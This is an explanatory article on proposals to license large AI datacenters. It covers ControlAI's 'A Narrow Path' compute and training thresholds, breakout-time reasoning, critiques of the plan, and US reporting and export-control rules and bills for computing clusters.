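# Licensing of large datacenters capable of frontier AI training

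## Why a licence would attach to the datacenter

Datacenter licensing is a proposed form of AI regulation under which a company would need government permission to run a computing facility above a certain speed. "A Narrow Path", a plan published by Andrea Miotti and co-authors in October 2024, includes licences for fast facilities, with oversight and reporting duties for their operators. The plan aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more powerful than humans, for at least 20 years. Miotti is the founder and chief executive of ControlAI, a non-profit in Britain and the United States that says its work includes drafting bills, running campaigns and influencing policymakers.

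### The case for regulating hardware

Developers build an AI model from data, algorithms and compute, which can mean either the chips or the amount of calculation they perform. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can regulate compute far more easily than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm and send it abroad in minutes. But chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep other people away from them and an inspector can count them.

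The argument assumes that frontier training, the training of general-purpose models at or near the largest scale of the day, needs enormous amounts of hardware. So far it has. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, report that the training compute of notable models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. The cost of the hardware limits the number of companies a regulator would have to deal with. Colossus, built by Elon Musk's xAI and the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and cost about $7 billion in hardware alone.

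Facilities this large are hard to miss. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images, permits and company statements, and sometimes infers a site's power from visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing hardware in November, more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI's database left out most of the world's AI chips at launch, when the 13 large American sites in it held about 15% of the global stock, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It is less clear whether a state could find a facility that its owner wanted to hide.

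The concentrated supply chain would also help regulators. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the sensitive nuclear goods under international control. A licensing agency could therefore check its list of facilities against the sales records of very few firms. The finished machines are also concentrated geographically. Pilz and colleagues found about three-quarters of the computing performance in their dataset in the United States. Their data covered only 10 to 20% of the world total, but if the sample is as representative as they believe, an American law alone would reach most of the relevant capacity.

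Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months. A datacenter could therefore train a better model each year on the same hardware, and a legal threshold would become outdated unless someone kept lowering it. Sastry and colleagues add that some small, specialised models may be dangerous despite needing little compute, but they would still leave small-scale compute alone to limit the intrusion on privacy and other values. The twelve mechanisms they sketch, which range from a chip registry to remote enforcement through the hardware, do not include a datacenter licence, and someone could accept everything they say about compute and still prefer a lighter measure.

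### The size of a run and the speed of a facility

Two units run through the debate, and a threshold makes no sense until it is clear which one applies. FLOP counts arithmetic operations on decimal numbers and measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s counts operations per second and measures how fast a chip, or a building full of chips, can calculate. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens FLOP to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would be the car's speed. A simple product links them:

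size of run (FLOP) = peak speed (FLOP/s) × fraction of peak achieved × time (seconds)

Belfield puts the compute used to train GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A facility with a peak speed of 10^19 FLOP/s would need about 23 days to do that running constantly at its peak. Real runs are slower, and at 40% of peak the same job would take about 58 days.

A rule for facilities has to use FLOP/s, a measure of speed, rather than FLOP, a count of operations. The count rises for as long as the machines run, so even a small cluster would eventually cross any threshold in FLOP. A facility's speed is the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed, so it is knowable as soon as they are installed. The draft treaty in *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to prevent superintelligence, uses both kinds of unit. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP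 and covers clusters of 16 or more H100-equivalents.

An H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, or about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and Pilz and colleagues describe how developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit formats. If a legal threshold didn't name a format, the same datacenter could be measured at several different speeds.

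In the table below, costs follow the Colossus average of $35,000 per chip, and the last column assumes full speed throughout.

| Speed at 16-bit precision | H100-equivalents | Hardware cost | Power | Time for a run the size of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | $3.5 million | 0.1 MW | 6.3 years |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | $350 million | 10 MW | 23 days |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | $3.5 billion | 100 MW | 2.3 days |

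The power figures are rough. Colossus needed 300 MW for its 200,000 chips, or 15 MW per 10,000 chips. The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) that the world's stock of AI chips came to more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and required over 10,000 MW. That is closer to 7 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

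These speeds have also quickly become less exceptional. A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents was the largest in the world in September 2024, the month before "A Narrow Path" came out. By late May 2026, Epoch AI put the largest site at about 760,000, and about twenty of the sites it tracks had passed 100,000. The size of the largest site has been doubling every seven months. At the bottom of the table, 100 H100s fill a few server racks, and many universities could afford them.

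### Four levels of control

The lightest requirement a government can impose on a datacenter is a reporting duty. The operator must tell an agency that the facility exists and give details such as its location, computing speed and owner. The agency cannot refuse permission and can only punish operators for failing to report or making false statements.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines registration as a requirement that a person, company or product "be known to a government agency" in order to operate legally in a jurisdiction. Cars and pesticides, for example, must be registered. Hadfield proposes registration for frontier models, under which a developer would have to disclose information but would not have to meet any standard or pass any test. The agency would have no grounds to refuse a complete and honest filing. But commercial buyers would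 have to check that a model's registration was valid, so the agency could later block commercial sales of the model by suspending its registration. A datacenter registry could work similarly by forbidding customers to rent from an unlisted facility. As of early 2026, Hadfield found no registration regime specific to AI in the United States, while China had registries for algorithms and chatbots.

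Filing rules work only as well as they are enforced. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), a law review article, cites the American register of clinical trials, where one study found that almost 55% of sampled trials had broken the reporting rules. Officials could impose fines of thousands of dollars a day but avoided doing so.

An operator that needs a licence must satisfy the agency before it can proceed. The agency judges the application against set criteria and may refuse it, attach conditions, or revoke the licence if the operator breaks them. Registration puts the burden on the state instead, because a registered operator can carry on until the state finds a reason to intervene. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* notes that regulators do not clearly separate the two, and that many "registration" regimes require official approval, which makes them licensing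 regimes in practice. A regime is better classified by whether the agency can refuse an operator that has filled in every form correctly than by its name.

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that licensing AI would require a dedicated agency and clear criteria or standards, which might take years to establish, and that the burden could fall hardest on those with the fewest resources. For datacenters, who bears that burden depends heavily on the licensing threshold. A firm that has spent $350 million on chips can afford a compliance department, but a university laboratory with 100 chips may not be able to. The American government has avoided licensing of any kind. According to a Hoover Institution paper, a June 2026 executive order on sharing frontier models with federal evaluators rules out any reading that would authorise licensing.

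A ceiling bans every facility above a set limit, so the only question is whether a facility exceeds it. Operators cannot apply for a licence to go above the limit, and the agency has no applications to judge or conditions to set.

A state can also have the power to shut down datacenters without requiring them to be licensed. ControlAI advised on a 2026 amendment in the British Parliament that would let the government order datacenters to shut down in an AI emergency. Officials can use such a power only once an emergency has begun, and it does not let them decide who may open a datacenter.

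### Whose permission, and for what

The company that runs a datacenter holds its licence, but often trains no models there. Epoch AI lists Amazon as the owner of New Carlisle and Anthropic as its user. It lists Oracle as the owner of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI as its user. If a regulator withdrew Oracle's licence, OpenAI's work at Abilene would stop even if OpenAI had broken no rule. If OpenAI were at fault, it could try to move the work to another licensed site.

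A licence to train a model attaches to the developer instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version built into the chips, which would block very large training runs unless the developer held a cryptographic licence. An authority would issue the licence after some form of audit. The licence would expire after a set time, so the authority could end it by declining to renew it. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually approve frontier runs one by one, as they do rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a mixed arrangement in which developers notify a government before training a highly capable model. Compute providers, the companies that own and run the datacenters, check the notification before granting access, but the licence still belongs to the developer.

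Permits for land, water and electricity deal with what a building takes from its surroundings, so an official would ask much the same questions about an aluminium smelter that wanted as much power. They also don't account for changes in computing speed. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, the same electricity would support more than four times the computing speed after five years, so an operator who replaced old chips with new ones could exceed a licensing threshold without a larger building or grid connection.

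### Capacity and use

The main limit of a facility licence is that speed measures what a datacenter could do, which may have little to do with how it is used. Companies use AI datacenters to experiment on, train and deploy models, as Epoch AI notes, and may divide one site among many jobs and customers. Answering a single user's request takes very little compute, but for a system with hundreds of millions of users, the total can exceed the compute spent on training by several orders of magnitude, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. A threshold in FLOP/s would not distinguish a datacenter used for a frontier training run from one with identical chips used for a chatbot service.

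A developer might also spread one training run over several sites, each below the threshold. Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push companies towards distributed training anyway. Whether such a run would need a licence depends on what counts as one facility. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI groups buildings that are less than about 10 km apart and share an owner or operator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts thousands of high-end chips as one large-scale cluster even when they are in many locations. The wider definition closes the loophole, but the licence would then no longer apply to a single site that an inspector can visit.

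*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the regulator's task into two steps. The first is to exclude compute that could not support a large training run. A threshold in FLOP/s can do this, and it exempts most owners from further checks. The second is to check that nobody is using the remaining compute for a prohibited run, which requires evidence from inside the facility. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run.

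## ControlAI's licensing scheme

*A Narrow Path* places the datacenter licence in Phase 0, the first of its three phases. Phase 0 consists of the laws and institutions that countries should set up immediately to hold off superintelligence for the plan's 20 years. Phase 1 would add international bodies to stop the national rules from collapsing under rivalry between states. In Phase 2, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

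Miotti called the 20-year figure a "forcing function" in the Future of Life Institute's October 2024 podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Once the plan names a number, its drafters have to ask whether the measures would together hold for that long. A licensing rule that only made large training runs more visible would not meet that standard.

### From training runs to datacenters

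The plan's tiers originated in Miotti's *Taking control* (2023), a paper addressed to the governments about to meet at Britain's AI Safety Summit. Below a "danger threshold", developers could carry on as before. Above it, they would have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Above a higher "moratorium threshold", which Miotti put at 10^24 FLOP, only a single international laboratory could develop AI.

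Those limits applied to training runs. The paper treated datacenters mainly as places to monitor, and as a means of stopping a run in an emergency, when the government would contact the developer or its compute provider. Officials would rehearse this every few months, for example by arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

The later plan kept the tiers, changed the numbers and added limits on facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and list these thresholds from the plan's April 2025 edition:

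| | Licence needed above | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Datacenter | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |

The scheme's ceiling on training runs is a thousand times higher than the one Miotti proposed in 2023. The earlier cap would have prohibited GPT-4, which Belfield estimates took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but under the later one its developer could have applied for a licence. In the 2023 paper, Miotti expected the threshold to change as algorithms improved, but better algorithms are a reason to lower a cap, not to raise it.

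Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the plan would limit each datacenter's total computing power as well as the size of each training run. A site with 20,000 H100-equivalents would therefore exceed the speed ceiling even if its owner used it only to answer chatbot queries. How much the ceiling restricts a company with several neighbouring buildings depends on what counts as one datacenter.

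### Three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for policymakers in circulation by May 2025, proposes turning national AI safety institutes, which currently study and test models, into independent regulators. These regulators would issue three kinds of licence.

The datacenter licence, which ControlAI calls a compute licence, covers cloud providers and datacenters operating above 10^17 FLOP/s. Developers need a training licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP. To get one, they must present detailed plans for reducing risk, in line with the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The plans must include procedures for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable risks. An application licence covers products that other developers build on a licensed model. Approval is automatic unless the product significantly increases the model's capabilities.

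If a developer rents a datacenter to train a model the size of GPT-4, the datacenter's operator needs a compute licence and the developer needs a training licence. A third company that later adapts the finished model needs an application licence. A university that owns 200 H100s and trains only small models needs just a compute licence.

The regulator would judge safety mainly when deciding on training licences. In *Taking control*, Miotti wanted developers to provide positive evidence that their systems were safe, but conceded that AI experts do not know how to provide it. The brief requires risk plans, which are easier to produce. For the compute licence, ControlAI names only two conditions, hardware tracking and know-your-customer checks. An operator that met both would presumably get its licence, so the scheme might differ little from registration unless the regulator wanted to revoke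 the licence.

Compute thresholds miss models that become more capable through better algorithms. To catch these, regulators would compare models with human remote workers, Miotti told the Future of Life Institute. A model that outperformed the workers would count as having crossed a compute threshold, however little computation its training took. ControlAI would also prohibit some kinds of AI at any scale, including systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and systems that develop other AI systems. These rules apply to models and their developers, but a datacenter's status depends only on its hardware. An operator with 90 H100s would therefore need no licence, even if a customer was training a dangerous model on them.

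### What operators would have to do

The know-your-customer check comes from banking, where banks must identify their clients. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the American government require compute providers to do the same. They argued that the checks could warn of sudden advances in AI capabilities and close loopholes in export controls. In ControlAI's scheme, the check also connects two of the licences, because an operator that knows who is renting its chips can ask whether a customer planning a very large run holds a training licence.

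The check does little when the operator and the developer are the same company. xAI, for instance, built Colossus to train its own models, so there is no outside customer to identify. For such sites the regulator would have to rely on other measures. Koopmanschap and Barten find several in the plan:

- reports on how operators use their compute
- a registry of where chips are
- inspectors on site
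- "kill switches" that can stop the hardware
- approval from an authority before training starts

They also list satellite and aerial surveillance and monitoring of electricity use as parts of the plan, which could help find undeclared sites. They do not list challenge inspections, which the inspected party cannot schedule, or rerunning a developer's workload to check its declaration. An inspector could confirm that a datacenter held the declared number of chips but still have to rely on the operator's account of how they had been used.

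Compute providers would have to build in a switch for shutting down a customer's work. A commenter on the launch post for *A Narrow Path* pointed out that using the switch would be costly for the provider or developer, so they might be slow to act. The commenter suggested giving control of it to the regulator and letting companies sue the regulator for damages over needless shutdowns. This seems a better arrangement for emergencies, though a remote switch controlled by the government would also be a target for hackers. The drills in *Taking control* would at least show how long a reluctant provider took to respond.

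### What the regulator could do

Under ControlAI's brief, a regulator could prosecute a developer that built a prohibited kind of AI, revoke its licences and delete its systems. An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order models or applications to be shut down. According to a reviewer who studied the plan itself in 2025, it goes further and would let regulators stop training runs or whole projects, revoke licences permanently, and have teams fired and individuals prosecuted. In extreme cases, the reviewer says, regulators could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

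These penalties suit developers better than datacenter operators. The brief sets out revocation, deletion and prosecution for breaches of the rules on dangerous AI, but no separate penalty for an operator that keeps poor customer records. The obvious sanction is to revoke the operator's licence, but a regulator might hesitate to do that over poor records because it would also stop the customers' work. The scheme would probably need fines as well.

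ControlAI's British version of the brief has the same three licences and thresholds, but it is milder because it omits the sentence on revocation, deletion and prosecution. The regulator would be the UK's AI Security Institute, which would be independent but under the government's technology department.

### The purpose of the speed ceiling

The thresholds for datacenter speed correspond to those for the size of a training run. A datacenter at the 10^19 FLOP/s ceiling, running constantly at its full rated speed, would take about 12 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, enough to require a training licence. It would take about 3.2 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the point at which a run becomes illegal. A datacenter at the licensing threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s would also take about 3.2 years to perform 10^25 FLOP.

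A developer would need more than three years to complete a prohibited run in a single lawful datacenter, and just as long to complete a licensable run in a datacenter too small to need a licence. Both figures are for hardware running at its full rated speed, which is optimistic. At 40% of that speed, the prohibited run would take 7.9 years.

Miotti compared this delay to "breakout time" in nuclear arms control, the time a state needs to produce enough material for a bomb after deciding to break the rules. He told the Future of Life Institute that a regulator could calculate the delay in advance from the size of the datacenter, without new monitoring technology. If the law limited only the size of runs, a company could own enough chips to break the limit within days, and officials would have to catch the run in progress. With the speed ceiling, the company would first have to smuggle in more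 chips. To perform 10^27 FLOP in six months at full speed, it would need about 63,000 H100-equivalents, more than six times the lawful number.

The delay applies only to a single datacenter. A hundred datacenters at the ceiling could in principle do the same work together in 12 days. When the interviewer raised this, Miotti answered that slow connections between distant sites make such runs inefficient, and that monitoring and sanctions would have to deal with anyone who tried. Inefficiency is weak protection against a hundredfold increase in hardware, because the run would still finish in about four months if the combined sites worked at only a tenth of their rated speed. The licence could help with monitoring, since customer records from many operators might reveal that one developer was renting all the datacenters.

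Better algorithms would also shorten the delay, because a developer could reach the same capabilities with a smaller run. For similar reasons, *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on how to enforce a pause in AI development, argues against fixed caps on chips or training compute. It proposes setting the limit by how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones. This is closer to what ControlAI wants to achieve, but much harder to write into a licence than a chip count, because nobody can measure how many months separate today's models from dangerous ones.

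### How today's datacenters compare

When Miotti described the limit on each datacenter as "pretty high", the largest datacenter in the world was already about ten times as fast as the limit allows.

The gap has since grown, and by late May 2026 the largest site in Epoch AI's data was at 76 times the ceiling. If the record size kept growing at its usual pace, it would reach roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents by early December. Epoch AI's reported power capacity for Amazon's New Carlisle site suggests a similar figure, assuming its chips need about as much power as the world average. The last row of this table uses the 1.4 million estimate, and all times assume full rated speed.

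| Datacenter | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| At the licensing threshold (10^17 FLOP/s) | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| At the ceiling (10^19 FLOP/s) | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| Largest site, late 2026 (about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s) | 2 hours | 8 days |

The compute licence would therefore cover medium-sized datacenters, from about 100 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. The sites where companies now train frontier models are far above this range, so their owners could not license them. The owners would have to remove most of the chips or, if the regulator allowed it, divide them among separate facilities.

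Training could continue on a smaller scale. At 40% of its rated speed, a datacenter at the ceiling could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, six times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. The speed ceiling would restrict a company training in a single datacenter more than the 10^27 FLOP limit would, since no developer is likely to spend the eight years needed to reach that limit on one run. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that more advanced work would move to GUARD, a proposed international laboratory with military-grade security, which would share results with member countries after showing that the results were safe.

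### Objections from the 2025 reviews

In June 2025 Apart Research, an organisation that runs short research competitions on AI safety, held a policy sprint in which participants looked for weaknesses in the plan. The plan relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians, and one reviewer argued that China's political system does not allow for them. A Chinese regulator would come under pressure from the central government, local officials and the companies themselves. It might begin by tolerating a little under-reporting and end up overlooking an attempt to build superintelligence.

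Local officials are a particular obstacle to enforcing a datacenter licence, because they tend to see datacenters as sources of growth and prestige. The reviewer cited China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, when local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only after the central government sent its own inspectors.

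The reviewer proposes requiring competence and outside verification instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry already works this way. Its nuclear agencies belong to ministries under Communist Party control, but the IAEA also carries out inspections under treaty. This model suits the compute licence rather well, because foreign inspectors could count the chips in a building without trusting the local regulator's judgement. They would find it harder to second-guess a regulator's approval of a developer's risk plan, so the objection remains stronger against the training licence.

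Another entry, *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (2025) by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, criticized "a lack of equity in the licensing framework". The licensing threshold partly supports this criticism, since a laboratory with slightly more than 100 H100s would have the same duties as a company with 10,000. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for harmless applications but no equivalent for small datacenters.

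Raising the licensing threshold to 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents, would exempt many more of these laboratories. But an unlicensed datacenter just below that speed could perform 10^25 FLOP in about four months rather than three years. A simpler licence for universities would probably weaken the scheme less. Giftson T asked for oversight to start at chip manufacture and for a moratorium on general AI systems until researchers have better tools to analyse them, but doubted that even these stricter controls would guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

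The most general objection is that a system able to stop everyone on earth from building superintelligence would be authoritarian. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that people already accept such limits, since nobody may build a nuclear or biological weapon at home. He also argued that early controls would protect privacy, because governments can now concentrate on a small number of large facilities but would need much more intrusive surveillance to contain dangerous AI if it spread to ordinary households.

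The second argument is stronger, but it supports the ceiling more than the licensing threshold. A regulator that monitored only datacenters above 10^19 FLOP/s would deal with large, expensive sites, while one that licensed everything above 10^17 FLOP/s would also collect information about the customers of businesses with a few racks of chips. That is still much less intrusive than surveillance of private homes, and Miotti accepts that there is a trade-off.

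### ControlAI's later position

ControlAI was still asking for a datacenter licence in spring 2025. Its brief to policymakers includes both licensing thresholds but neither of the ceilings. In 2026 the group took a different approach in Britain with the amendment on emergency shutdowns, which does not involve licensing.

*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay by Leahy and Alfour for ControlAI, opposes a ban on building new datacenters in the United States. It argues that a ban would not directly address the risks and would still allow someone to build dangerous AI, and that governments should prohibit superintelligence itself. Opposing a ban is compatible with licensing, because a licensed company could keep building, but it is hard to reconcile with the plan's speed ceiling. The ceiling would outlaw the datacenters that frontier developers already have and every new one of the size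 they now want. Without it, though, there would be almost no breakout time. A regulator would know who owned and who rented the chips, but the largest licensed site could complete a prohibited run in little more than a week.

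## American rules and bills for large datacenters

No law in the United States requires a licence to run a large datacenter. The federal government has come closest with export controls, using its power over chip sales to set conditions for datacenters abroad. At home, officials and members of Congress have mostly proposed that owners report what they have.

### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in one datacenter, could together perform 10^20 operations per second, and were connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

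The networking condition helps identify machines suited to training, because chips working on one training run must constantly exchange results. Chips serving thousands of unrelated customers can use slower links.

In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS kept the speed trigger, raised the networking trigger to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the condition that the machines share a datacenter. Separate buildings with fast enough links between them could have counted as one cluster. The draft didn't specify the precision of the "integer or floating-point operations" it counted, so the number of chips needed to reach the speed trigger depended on which precision was used. It would take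 about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision but only about 50,000 at 8-bit, because an H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit.

Owners would have had to email BIS every quarter about clusters they had or planned to acquire within six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. The topics BIS had to ask about, such as training plans, security and safety test results, all concerned models. They did not include a cluster's location or speed, although the order required owners to report both and BIS could add questions.

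BIS could not have refused anyone permission for a cluster under this system. The draft rule set no penalty, but under the Defense Production Act of 1950, on which it was based, a wilful failure to report is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, which would together spend about 5,000 hours a year complying.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had made the rule final, so the quarterly reports never began.

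### The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act

A statute would have been harder to undo. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which used the same figures of 10^20 operations per second and 100 Gbit/s. The bill's definition covers co-located machines with that total computing speed, "including" those with fast links, so a site with slower links would arguably have counted too.

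The bill would have required owners to report their datacenters, but not to register them or hold a licence. Reports would have had to give only the facility's location and owner, not its computing speed or customers. The bill left deadlines to later regulations. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office could have fined owners up to $1 million a day for failing to report, but would have had no power to stop a datacenter from opening.

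Before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer would have had to test it for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and send the office the results. The office could then have taken 90 days to review them and prohibited the release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. A company could still have built any datacenter and finished any training run before the government could intervene, whereas ControlAI wants the government to decide before the run.

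Chip sellers and cloud companies would also have had to carry out know-your-customer checks, but only on foreign customers, so the checks would not have revealed an American developer renting several datacenters for one training run.

The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after Romney introduced it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its successor

BIS went much further in the *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which it issued in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for sales that BIS thought safe. The law firm Gibson Dunn explained in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that companies from 18 allies could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect refusal. Most other countries faced limits on quantity.

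BIS set those limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same TPP at both lengths, so the unit avoids the ambiguity in the 2024 reporting rule. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. A company in the middle group could buy 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS would normally approve larger sales until the country had received 790 million TPP, or about 49,000 H100s, over three years, and would normally refuse them after that.

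Datacenter operators could get around the country limit by becoming "validated end users". This status resembled a datacenter licence, because an operator applied once and then received chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The rule created two versions:

- A universal authorisation let companies from the United States and its allies build in most countries. They could keep no more than 25% of their computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group. American companies had to keep at least half at home.
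- A national authorisation was open to companies from anywhere except the embargoed countries. It covered one country at a time, with caps that BIS meant to keep about a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models.

Applicants for the national version had to meet conditions on ownership, staff, suppliers and physical security, and to accept audits and reporting. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, security requirements included FedRAMP High, the American government's standard for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. The owner of the chips had to apply, even if other companies owned or guarded the building, and BIS could ask those companies for written assurances. A domestic licence could use the same arrangement at sites where different companies own the chips and the building.

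BIS could refuse an application, and wilful violations of export law carry fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. But the conditions were mainly meant to keep chips and models away from China, and they did not require an operator to show that a model trained on its chips would be safe.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one, the law firm Jenner & Block reported in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

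On 19 November 2026, BIS issued a new rule that formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule but filled one of the gaps it left. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarised the new rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In a third country, a Chinese company could therefore rent chips that it could not legally buy.

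Exporters now need a licence if they know that a datacenter will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s, to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Datacenters that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. BIS counts "linked" datacenters, sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole, together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them. A domestic licence would need a similar definition to stop developers from avoiding it by splitting a training run among datacenters.

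Whether a datacenter needs this licence depends on its customers as well as its hardware. A datacenter in Malaysia that serves only American companies does not need one, but it may if it takes on a large Chinese customer.

### Senator Warner's 2026 package

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia announced a package of AI bills on 21 July 2026. One covers datacenters and another covers frontier models, with little connection between them.

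The *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would apply to datacenters with a power demand of 25 MW or more, whether or not they run AI. Operators would report their water and electricity use, backup generators and emissions every year, and would submit estimates for new sites 180 days before opening. They would not have to disclose their chips, computing speed or customers. The government would publish the reports, which Warner's office presents as a way for communities to plan for datacenters (*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026).

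Some provisions would still be useful to a licensing agency. Peak electricity demand gives a rough idea of how many chips a site could run. Officials could also check an operator's figures with its electricity supplier, and companies could not use confidentiality agreements to block the disclosures. However, the bill exempts datacenters that the federal government owns and operates for its own use.

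The state could not refuse permission to open a site. Fines would reach $50,000 a day for negligent failures to report and $100,000 a day for knowing ones. The law firm King & Spalding noted in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the bill does not say which federal agency would collect the fines. The bill would also withhold a tax break from AI datacenters that did not meet a green-building standard.

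Under Warner's other bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. They would have to hand over the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the software needed to run it. They would also have to enter the model in a public registry. A developer that withheld access would have a week to comply, after which it could be fined at least $100,000 a day.

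The NSA could offer advice but not block the release. King & Spalding call this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The requirement applies only when a company is about to put a model on the market, so a developer could train a model and use it internally without telling the NSA.

Neither bill has advanced far. The Senate referred the datacenter bill to its Finance Committee in July, and the frontier model bill still had no co-sponsors in August, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*. King & Spalding thought both were unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends in January 2027, when any unfinished bill lapses.

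In June 2026, Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced a House bill that would require AI datacenters above 50 MW to report their environmental footprint every year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026).

The table converts the thresholds to H100-equivalents. The range for Warner's bill assumes 7 to 15 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents.

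| Measure | Trigger | H100-equivalents | What the state could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS reporting rule, 2024 | 10^20 operations per second, 300 Gbit/s | 100,000 | Nothing |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 | Release of a model |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | More than 26.9 million TPP a year for one company | 1,700 | Chip exports |
| BIS remote-access rule, 2026 | More than 12 million TPP for customers from embargoed countries | 750 | Chip exports |
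| Warner's datacenter bill, 2026 | 25 MW | 17,000 to 36,000 | Nothing |

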